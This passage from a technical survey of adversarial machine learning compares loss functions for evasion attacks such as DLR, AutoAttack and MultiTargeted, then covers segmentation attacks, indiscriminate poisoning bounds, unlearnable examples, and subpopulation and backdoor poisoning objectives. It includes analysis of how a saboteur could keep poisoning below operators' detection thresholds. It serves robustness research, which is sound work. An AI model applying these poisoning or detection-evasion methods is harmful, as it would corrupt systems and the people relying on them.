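$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

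When $p_y$ is close to 1, every weight in this sum is close to 0. A tiny gradient does little harm to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, but if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the attack has no signs to use.

Large logits can be enough to cause this. Multiplying all of them by 100 doesn't change any label, but pushes $p_y$ towards 1. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Division alone made the attack much stronger without changing the classifier's decisions. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also reports that measured accuracy under PGD changes clearly as the logits are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

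The untargeted margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, avoids the vanishing weights but still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits, which gives the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \,-\, z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

$z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. It lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and becomes positive only when the model is wrong. The table shows the three losses at three scales for a model that is right.

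| Logits (correct class first) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 100, 60, 20 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | −40 | −0.5 |
| 1000, 600, 200 | $2 \times 10^{-174}$ | −400 | −0.5 |

The last cross-entropy value is far too small for the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, so it becomes zero.

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size with one that halves when progress stalls. Across 43 defended models, this improved PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping cross-entropy. DLR improves on the margin loss mainly by avoiding its worst failures. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained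 to resist changes of limited $L_2$ size.

*AutoAttack*, the test suite from this work, combines four attacks. Two use the improved PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a class-targeted version of DLR. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published deterministic defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases. The defence by Atzmon and colleagues has an accuracy of 81.30% on unaltered images, which the cross-entropy attack reduced only to 79.67% and the targeted DLR attack reduced to 41.16%.

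Cross-entropy is still worth including in the suite because it was the strongest of the attacks on randomised defences. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that the margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between losses within a run gave a stronger attack. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss reduced robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR by 1.39 points.

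### Trying each wrong class in turn

The untargeted margin loss can miss an error even when its gradient is healthy, because it targets whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) illustrates this with a three-class model whose input is a single number. Increasing the number raises the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake the correct class. Decreasing it raises the score of class 2, which does overtake the correct class. If PGD starts from a random point above the original input, it climbs to the upper limit and stays there, with the label still correct. Each start has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side, so two starts find the error with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

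MultiTargeted instead uses a different surrogate in each run, maximising $z_t - z_y$ for one wrong class $t$ at a time. In the example, one run for class 1 and one for class 2 always find the error. The attack objective is still class-untargeted, since any error counts as a success, and only the surrogate has a target.

For a linear model, $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of the input, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point if the permitted inputs form a convex set, such as a box around the original. The margin loss is the maximum of several such functions, so it can have several peaks. Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that, for a linear model with $C$ classes, $C - 1$ runs of MultiTargeted always find an error if one exists.

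They also attacked a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Among inputs where an error was possible, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Good defences leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is likely to miss more errors on the models that researchers most want to test.

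Neural networks are not linear, but those trained on attacked images tend to be nearly linear close to a given image. With the same amount of computation, robust accuracies on three well-known models were:

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

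On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model is much less linear, which makes many starting points more useful than many targets. The gains on CIFAR-10 look small, but extra restarts had stopped improving ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, changing the surrogate also affected which defence looked better. A network with denoising layers beat a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were level under MultiTargeted.

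Croce and Hein found larger differences. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of DLR was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. Robust accuracy for one defence, by Kim and Wang, was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack tried nine target classes while the untargeted one had five restarts, so extra computation may account for part of the gap.

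Cross-entropy also has a flaw that better search cannot fix: the permitted input that maximises it can be classified correctly even when another permitted input is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier for which this happens, and shows that BETA, an attack that maximises margins, finds the error. For example, suppose a classifier assigns three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on one permitted input, and 0.48, 0.52 and 0 on another, with the correct class listed first. Cross-entropy is higher for the first input (0.92 against 0.73), but only the second is misclassified.

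### When the mean loss and the number of errors disagree

With two classes, maximising cross-entropy on a single input finds an error whenever one is possible. The model is wrong exactly when the correct class has a probability below one half, which means a loss above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The mean loss over several inputs can still be a poor measure of how many errors an attack causes. The table compares two attacks on four inputs.

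| | Losses on the four inputs | Mean loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Attack B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 |

Attack A has more than twice the mean loss of attack B but causes only a quarter of the errors. Most of A's loss comes from one input, on which the attack makes the model extremely confident in a wrong answer. The correct class has a probability of about 0.01% on that input, but 49% would have been enough for an error.

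This conflict arises when the attacker has to use one manipulation for all the inputs, as with poisoned training data or a single sticker meant to fool a camera from every angle. Raising the loss on one input may then mean giving up errors on the others. An attacker who can alter each input separately can avoid the conflict by combining the two attacks, taking A's version of the first input and B's version of the others, which gives four errors and a higher mean loss than either attack alone.

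It also arises when the inputs share a budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can change some inputs more than others within a limit on the total change. To cause the most errors, such an attacker should use the budget first on the inputs that take the least change to misclassify. Le and colleagues' attack searches for nearby errors, then divides the budget between inputs. It produced the lowest accuracy in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

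They also prove how rarely a loss can stand in for the error count when the aim is to rank *models* by robustness. The two rankings always agree only if the loss has the form

$$\ell = b_y + a \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{error}], \qquad a > 0$$

where $b_y$ is a constant that may depend on the true label. That is the error count again, stretched and shifted, so it has no useful gradient either. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all fail the condition. For these losses, a model that is wrong almost everywhere under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than a model that is never wrong.

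For a less extreme case, suppose that, under attack, one model always gives the correct class a probability of 0.51. It makes no errors and has a mean loss of 0.67. A second model gives the correct class 0.49 on 60% of inputs and 0.99 on the rest. It is wrong on 60% of inputs, but its mean loss is only 0.43. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error ranked in opposite orders. The theorem requires agreement for every possible dataset and model, so it doesn't show how often the rankings disagree in practice.

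### Image segmentation: effort spent on pixels already wrong

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "pedestrian". The attacker alters one image to try to flip 100,000 or more of these labels at once. Because changing one part of the image can affect predictions elsewhere, the pixels compete in the same way as the four inputs above.

Early attacks maximised the mean cross-entropy over all pixels. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to a pixel's logits is proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. A pixel with $p_y = 0.05$ therefore gets 19 times as much weight as one with $p_y = 0.95$, although the first is already misclassified. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) notes that in the worst case this prevents the attack from flipping the remaining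 correct pixels. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) says that the slow progress of these attacks led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

*SegPGD* (2022) introduced an attack that changes each pixel's weight in the loss as it runs. At first it uses only the pixels that the model still labels correctly, then it gradually brings the wrong ones back in, presumably to stop them from reverting to the right label. It converged faster than PGD and was stronger. A later method, CosPGD, weights each pixel by how similar the model's output is before and after the attack. The 2023 evaluation paper combined several losses in an ensemble called SEA, which beat SegPGD and CosPGD by a large margin. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) lists four losses in the ensemble, including one that ignores misclassified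 pixels.

Matyasko and colleagues put the weighting under the control of a single number $q$. For a pixel whose correct label has probability $p$, their loss is

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is $1 - p$, which is at most 1, so a pixel that is already misclassified can add little more to the loss. In the four-input example, the mean of $1 - p$ is 0.32 for attack A and 0.59 for attack B, so this loss ranks B, the attack with more errors, first.

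Differentiating shows that $L_q$ multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$. In the lower bound that Matyasko and colleagues derive for the gradient's size, the weight is greatest at

$$p^* = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

At $q = 0$ the attack concentrates on pixels with $p$ near one half, and at $q = -1$ on pixels with $p$ near two thirds. Cross-entropy puts the most weight on pixels with $p$ near zero, which are already badly misclassified.

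They found that the best fixed $q$ depended on the dataset, the model and the size of the permitted change. Their final attack therefore starts with a negative $q$, to work on confidently correct pixels, and raises it towards 1. They chose the schedule on separate validation images and gave every attack 300 steps and the same step-size rule, so the comparison isolates the loss. Their attack had the best average rank across three datasets.

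All these methods are designed to misclassify as many pixels as possible, or to lower a related measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. An attacker who wants a car to fail to detect one pedestrian gains nothing from mislabelled sky, however efficiently the loss distributes weight across pixels.

### Whether one attack is best everywhere

The loss is one component of an attack, and how well it works depends on the others. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, splits eight known attacks into components and recombines them in every possible way. The components are four losses, three ways of combining the model's derivatives, three distance measures, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables. This gives $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new.

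They ran these on seven datasets, covering images, malware, phishing and network intrusion, against both ordinary models and models trained on attacked inputs. The attacker's budget was the size of the change plus $\theta$ times the computing time, with $\theta$ between 0 and 2. For each budget, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. This is the result an ideal attacker would get by always picking the right method, and they call this ideal the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They then ranked each real attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the ideal one.

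No attack was best at every budget, but that is a demanding test with 576 attacks in the comparison. It is more informative that the rankings carried over poorly between distance measures, and that rankings from CIFAR-10 didn't match those from any other dataset. On MNIST, in one setting with an $L_2$ budget and no penalty for computing time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the robust model.

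In paired comparisons by Sheatsley and colleagues, cross-entropy beat DLR 96% of the time on robust CIFAR-10 models, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary models. Croce and Hein's averages favour DLR, but they include many defences with vanishing gradients, where cross-entropy fails badly. On the CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues, which had the same kind of training as the robust models in Sheatsley and colleagues' study, Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack was stronger than untargeted DLR, leaving 44.75% robust accuracy against 46.03%. Targeted DLR was stronger still, leaving 44.28%, but Sheatsley and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

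On ordinary models, the simplest loss, which only lowers the logit of the correct class, won 47% of the study's statistically significant comparisons, against 34% for cross-entropy and 18% for Carlini and Wagner's loss. All 576 attacks aimed to lower accuracy, so these differences come entirely from how the attacks search and how the study measures their cost.

Rankings of defences can depend on the budget too. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how comparisons between models change as the attack budget grows. It splits each result into the lead that the correct class starts with and how much of that lead the attack removes. Two models with the same robust accuracy at a small budget can have different amounts of lead left, so one can fail sooner than the other as the budget grows.

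## Lowering accuracy everywhere

Poisoned training data affects every prediction the trained model makes, and an indiscriminate attacker wants as many of those predictions as possible to be wrong. In Biggio and Roli's two-level problem, the attacker chooses the poison $D_p$ so that the victim, training on $D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p$, gets parameters $\theta^*$ with a high loss $L$ on the separate clean set $D_{\text{val}}$. That set stands in for the test data, which the attacker usually can't see. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

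### Why the problem is hard

The poison doesn't appear in $L$. It affects the test loss only by changing the trained parameters $\theta^*$, so an attacker who follows derivatives has to know how $\theta^*$ moves when a poisoned example $x_p$ moves. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the example moves. This gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_p}$$

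where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.

For example, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, trained to minimise the squared distance to 97 clean values that average 0 and three poisoned values that all equal $p$. Training gives the mean, $\theta^* = 0.03p$, so increasing $p$ by 1 increases $\theta^*$ by 0.03. $H$ is a single number here, but for ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11 million parameters, it has more than $10^{14}$ entries. A network's training loss can also have many minima, and the attacker may not know which one the victim's training will reach.

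Even with a simple model, it is hard to prove that an attack is the best possible. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied a classifier whose training has exactly one solution. They gave an exact solver an hour for each of 128 runs on eight small datasets, and none finished with a proof of optimality. Even with their new formulation, the solver's upper bound on the attacker's loss was 4% to 78% above the best loss found, depending on the dataset and the budget. Reported accuracy losses are therefore evidence of what an attacker can do, but a better attack may exist.

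Their faster, approximate attack also shows that the loss can rise with little change in the number of errors. On Spambase, a set of emails, 5% poison cut accuracy by 26.0 points and 20% poison cut it by 26.7. Between 5% and 20%, the attacker's objective, the total loss on clean training data, rose from about 908 to 998, because the extra poison changed the predicted probabilities but almost none of the predicted labels.

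### The min-max attack and its bound

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, made the problem easier by giving both sides the same function. Their attacker maximises the loss on the *training* data, poison included, which is the loss that the defender minimises:

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

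Here $n$ is the number of clean examples, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of examples that pass the defender's outlier filter, which deletes training points too far from the centre of their class.

The replacement takes three steps. First, if the model doesn't overfit, its test loss is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Second, adding the loss on the poison can't lower this number, because losses are never negative. Third, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the filter deletes few clean examples that matter. The first and third steps are approximations, so $M$ is an approximate upper bound on the test loss.

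$M$ is itself easy to bound. The defender picks the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so any other fixed $\theta$ gives a loss at least as high. Against a fixed $\theta$, the attacker's best poison is many copies of the single worst example that passes the filter. For every $\theta$, therefore,

$$M \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

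where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data, and the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 0.2. With 30% poison, no attack can push $M$ above $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so an average loss of 0.09 means an error rate of at most 9%.

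Their algorithm looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest bound. It repeatedly finds the worst permitted example for the current model, then updates the model to reduce the loss on that example and on the clean data. The examples it finds form the attack. If the loss is convex (so every local minimum is a global one) and the filter is fixed in advance, the gap between the attack's loss and the bound shrinks towards zero on large datasets.

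No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried on two image datasets pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, when the filter knew the true class centres. The certified limits were 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the reviews' many irrelevant word features, which allow harmful examples to look ordinary. Their later paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), also found that these filters protect the two image datasets but not IMDB or the Enron emails.

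A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could move the centres far enough to get points that were much more harmful through the filter, and the error on 1s and 7s rose from 1% to 40%. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets.

The combined loss is better as a bound than as an attack objective. Suppose the attacker adds the same strange image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 7. Whatever the model predicts, the two copies add at least $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ to the total cross-entropy. This raises the attacker's objective, but the model may classify every real digit as before. The bound remains valid because it only has to overestimate the damage.

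### Poisoning neural networks

In 2022, Lu and colleagues returned to the two-level problem and attacked neural networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Many earlier attacks had used two classes or about 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues found that two such attacks weakened as the training set grew, even when the share of poisoned data stayed fixed.

Their attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data. The attacker trains a second network that takes a clean image and its label and produces an altered image with the same label, instead of optimising poisoned images one at a time. This generator first learns to reproduce its input, so the poison starts out looking normal. The attack then alternates between one update of the generator, using the derivative through $H$, and 20 ordinary training steps for the victim. A standard numerical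 method computes the product with $H^{-1}$ without writing out the matrix. At the end, Lu and colleagues train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

The results below are for a 3% budget, which on MNIST means about 1,260 poisoned images added to 42,000 clean ones. Label flipping is a simple baseline that adds images with wrong labels.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | After the attack | Points lost | Lost to label flipping |
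|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% | 2.79 | 1.52 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 65.15% | 4.29 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 89.41% | 5.54 | 0.16 |

ResNet-18's accuracy fell by only 5.54 points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 5.05% to 10.59%. An attacker who profits from each error would care more about the doubling than about the drop in points.

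Much of the attack's effect depends on its objective. When Lu and colleagues used the combined training loss as the objective instead, logistic regression's accuracy fell by only 0.02 points, and the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST rose by 0.42 points. Anticipating the victim's training was just as important. When the attack left out the victim's training steps, accuracy fell by 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network.

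The attack took 75 hours against the MNIST convolutional network and 162 hours on eight GPUs against ResNet-18. Poison computed against the MNIST convolutional network also worked on the other two MNIST models, but poison computed against logistic regression lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 points. In Lu and colleagues' tests, between 76% and 88% of the accuracy loss remained after applying Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, although they say Sever significantly reduces the attack's effectiveness.

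Some later work keeps this formulation and changes one part. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the attack as a test case for a new way of solving two-level problems. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) adds a limit on how detectable the poison may be. In this second paper's formula, the attacker picks the clean inputs used to measure the damage. The attack is indiscriminate if those inputs are a representative sample and targeted if they are a chosen subset.

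### Why general damage is expensive

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compares poisoning with directly overwriting a model's parameters. On the MNIST convolutional network, a direct change half the size of the parameters cut accuracy by 24.78 points. The 2022 poisoning attack moved the parameters further, by 0.74 of their size, but cut accuracy by only 1.11 points. Parameters that do serious damage exist near the original ones, but a poisoning attacker has to get the victim's training to produce them.

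Training converges where the loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. For the model to converge to parameters other than those it would learn from clean data alone, the poison's gradients must cancel those of the clean examples. The clean examples' combined gradient is larger when the model gets more of them wrong, and when it does so more confidently.

For logistic regression, the 2023 paper turns this into a minimum budget. Write $s$ for the model's score on a clean example, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. Below

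$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{0.28}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{-s}{1+e^{s}}\right]\right\}$$

no poison of any kind can make training end at that model. A clean example with a score of −3 contributes 2.86 to the average, while one poisoned example can offset at most 0.28, so it takes about ten poisoned examples to hold a single confident error in place. Correct examples with positive scores contribute small negative amounts, which help the attacker slightly.

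The table applies the formula to invented models that are equally confident on every input.

| Clean inputs the model gets wrong | Minimum poison, 95% confidence ($s = \pm 3$) | Minimum poison, 73% confidence ($s = \pm 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | none |
| 10% | 57% | none |
| 50% | 488% | 83% |

To produce a model that is confidently wrong on half of all inputs, an attacker needs almost five poisoned examples for every clean one. For a model that is confidently wrong on only 5%, the minimum is 3 for every 100 clean ones. An attacker who wants only errors, not confident ones, can aim for a less confident model and use fewer poisoned examples. All these minimums assume that poisoned examples can take any values, so real limits on the data raise them.

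Neural networks can also often fit odd examples without changing their other predictions. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled digits as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. To lower accuracy everywhere, the attacker has to change predictions in regions full of clean examples. An attacker targeting one small group has fewer clean examples to overcome, provided predictions on the rest of the data can stay the same.

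### Who gains from lower accuracy

Steinhardt and colleagues compare indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack. But the two-level objective maximises loss on clean held-out data, which is close to what careful operators check before they release a model. The attack that scores best on it is therefore likely to be the easiest to notice.

A saboteur who wants the system to make harmful mistakes gains from every error the poisoned model makes while it is in use. Suppose the system makes 100,000 predictions a day. Its operators restore an older model after one day if accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points or more, and otherwise replace the model after 60 days.

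| Accuracy lost | Extra errors per day | Days in use | Extra errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1,500 | 60 | 90,000 |
| 5.5 points | 5,500 | 1 | 5,500 |
| 12 points | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |

If the operators test each model before release, the weakest of the three attacks does the most damage, because the test catches the two stronger ones before they cause any errors. Average error is a good measure of the saboteur's gain when the loss of accuracy is well below the 2-point threshold, but an optimiser that maximises average error without accounting for the threshold will exceed it. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a saboteur with a specific harm in mind would give more weight to the errors that cause it.

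**Someone who wants the system switched off**, perhaps an opponent of automated benefit decisions or face recognition, needs the operators to notice the errors. If they would withdraw the system only after accuracy fell by 10 points, a 5.5-point fall achieves nothing, and going beyond 10 adds nothing. Average error is a better guide when the attacker doesn't know the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 points, each extra point adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. However, operators who can restore an earlier model have little reason to shut the system down. A few shocking mistakes might discredit the system more than a general decline would, even though they would barely change the average.

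**A competitor** gains when customers switch to its product. If customers leave gradually as quality declines, average error on the inputs they care about is a reasonable measure of that gain. If they buy whichever product scores highest on a test, the attack must push the target's score below the competitor's. Lowering a classifier from 94.95% to 89.41% would put it behind a competing product at 91%, while a 3-point drop would leave it ahead. Customers must also notice the decline before the operators repair the model, which is more plausible in a one-off trial than for a product under daily monitoring.

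### Making scraped data useless

A data owner may want to stop other people from training on photographs they have copied without permission. *Unlearnable examples* are images that the owner has altered slightly before publishing them, so that models learn little of use from them. The outer objective is the same as before, a high loss on clean test data, but the owner alters existing training images instead of adding new ones:

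$$\max_{\sigma} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\{(x_i + \sigma_i,\, y_i)\}, \theta\big), \qquad \|\sigma_i\| \le \delta$$

$\sigma_i$ is the change to image $i$, and $\delta$ keeps it small enough that the picture still looks normal.

One of the best-known methods, by Huang and colleagues in 2021, uses the opposite surrogate to the min-max attack, choosing the changes that *minimise* the training loss. The model then learns to predict the label from a pattern in the noise, so it has little need to learn what the object looks like. It fails on clean photographs, which lack the pattern. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites evidence that unlearnable examples work by embedding such shortcuts. Maximising the loss can also work, but it takes a stronger optimiser. Images altered with 250 steps of projected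 gradient descent misled networks during training, but images altered with 20 steps did not.

Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of protected images. The second method is a simplified version of their own attack that doesn't explicitly limit the size of the changes.

| Share of training images protected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
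| Huang and colleagues' method | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 94.95% | 93.22% | 92.80% | 91.85% | 85.77% | 16.65% |

Existing methods of protecting images make accuracy collapse only when nearly all the training data is protected. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, conclude that these methods stop working when protected images are mixed with clean ones. They propose raising the error that even the best possible classifier would make, and report that this still works on mixed data.

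For many owners, though, how much a model gains from their data is a better measure than its overall accuracy. Suppose a company's model would reach 92% without one owner's photographs and 93% with them. If the protected photographs leave it at 92%, the company has gained nothing from copying them, although the model still works well. By this standard, the mixed-data results in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) look more favourable to protection. Adding protected images to clean ones improved accuracy only slightly over training on the clean ones alone, which suggests that the models learned little from the protected images. Zhang and colleagues' objection matters more to an owner who wants the whole model to fail.

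Unlike a saboteur, an owner who only wants the photographs left out of training succeeds if the company finds the poisoned photographs and deletes them. The owner fails if the company can remove the noise or train in a way that ignores it. *When Priors Backfire* reports that the protection is weaker against models that start from earlier training. The protection also has to withstand methods invented later, because the owner can't update copies that somebody has already downloaded.

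The company may train a different kind of model from the one the owner expected. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested protected images on a dataset with several tasks and found that they still worked well for training some other kinds of model, including semantic segmentation models. An owner who objects to any use of the images would need a high loss on every task a company might choose, but the usual objective measures loss on only one.

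## Confining the damage to one group of inputs

An attacker who wants errors on only one group of inputs does not have to outweigh the clean examples outside that group. Suppose someone poisons a lender's training data so that its model refuses applicants from one neighbourhood. The attack has to work on people from that neighbourhood who haven't applied yet, and the attacker may want every other decision to stay the same. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) formally defined this goal in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and tested attacks that pursue it on tables, images and text.

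### The filter function

The attacker chooses a *filter function* $\mathcal{F}$, which returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Write $A(D)$ for the model that the training algorithm $A$ produces from the clean data $D$, and $A(D \cup D_p)$ for the model it produces from the clean data and the poison together. The two quantities that matter are

$$\text{Target} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[A(D \cup D_p)(x) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[A(D)(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; \mathcal{F}(x) = 1\big]$$

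$$\text{Collat} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[A(D \cup D_p)(x) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[A(D)(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; \mathcal{F}(x) = 0\big]$$

*Target damage* is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and *collateral damage* is the rise outside it. If poisoning raises the error rate from 10% to 60% inside the group and from 8% to 9% outside it, the target damage is 50 percentage points and the collateral damage is 1 point. Both measures subtract the clean model's error rate, so they exclude errors that the model would have made without the attack.

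In the general template, the weight $w$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and the penalty $D(a)$ is the collateral damage. The objective is class-untargeted because any wrong label counts as a success, although the attacker could target one chosen label instead.

Subpopulation attacks cover the range between instance-targeted attacks, where the filter selects a single input, and indiscriminate attacks, where it selects every input. An indiscriminate attack has no collateral damage because no inputs fall outside the group.

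If the group makes up a share $p$ of all inputs, the overall error rate rises by

$$p \cdot \text{Target} + (1-p) \cdot \text{Collat}$$

If the neighbourhood supplies 1% of applicants, the damage above raises the overall error rate by $0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49$ points. Two thirds of that rise comes from outside the neighbourhood.

### The backdoor objective

In a backdoor attack, the group consists of the inputs that carry the trigger. Natural inputs almost never carry it, so Jagielski and colleagues measure collateral damage on the whole natural distribution, and target damage on the same distribution with the trigger added. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger and $t$ is the label the attacker wants, the objective is

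$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[A(D \cup D_p)(T(x)) = t]\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[A(D \cup D_p)(x) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[A(D)(x) \neq y]\big]$$

A subpopulation attacker, by contrast, needs no access to the inputs at the time of use, because members of the group arrive by themselves.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures the two terms separately for models that classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled example rows, which the attacker poisons. Success is the share of malicious rows with the trigger that the model classifies as benign, and accuracy on rows without the trigger shows the collateral damage. One of the triggers sets several standardised features to 10, far outside their usual range. Such extreme values might get a row past an unpoisoned model too, so the success rate might include evasion that the poison did not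 cause. Subtracting the unpoisoned model's success rate on the same triggered rows would separate the two effects.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) narrows the group to one malware author's samples. Its backdoor is meant to protect only those samples and leave other malware detectable. In the notation above, the filter returns 1 only for that author's files with the trigger, and other authors' malware counts as collateral.

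### Why the test has to use unseen members

If an attacker adds 30 photographs of green cars with the label "frog", the model may memorise those 30 and still recognise other green cars. A test on the same 30 photographs would show complete success, even if the attacker wanted errors on green cars in general and had failed to cause them.

Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into three parts that share no examples. The victim trains on one part, the attacker prepares the poison from another, and they measure the damage on group members from the third. They contrast this with an earlier attack on green cars in CIFAR-10, which targeted a fixed set of images and was not tested on other green cars.

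*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) uses the same kind of test for a bird species. It gives the attacker 20 photographs of the species and measures the success rate on the rest. The attack is clean-label, so the attacker cannot mislabel birds. The method requires the group's images to look alike, which the definition of a subpopulation attack does not.

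### Two ways to choose a group

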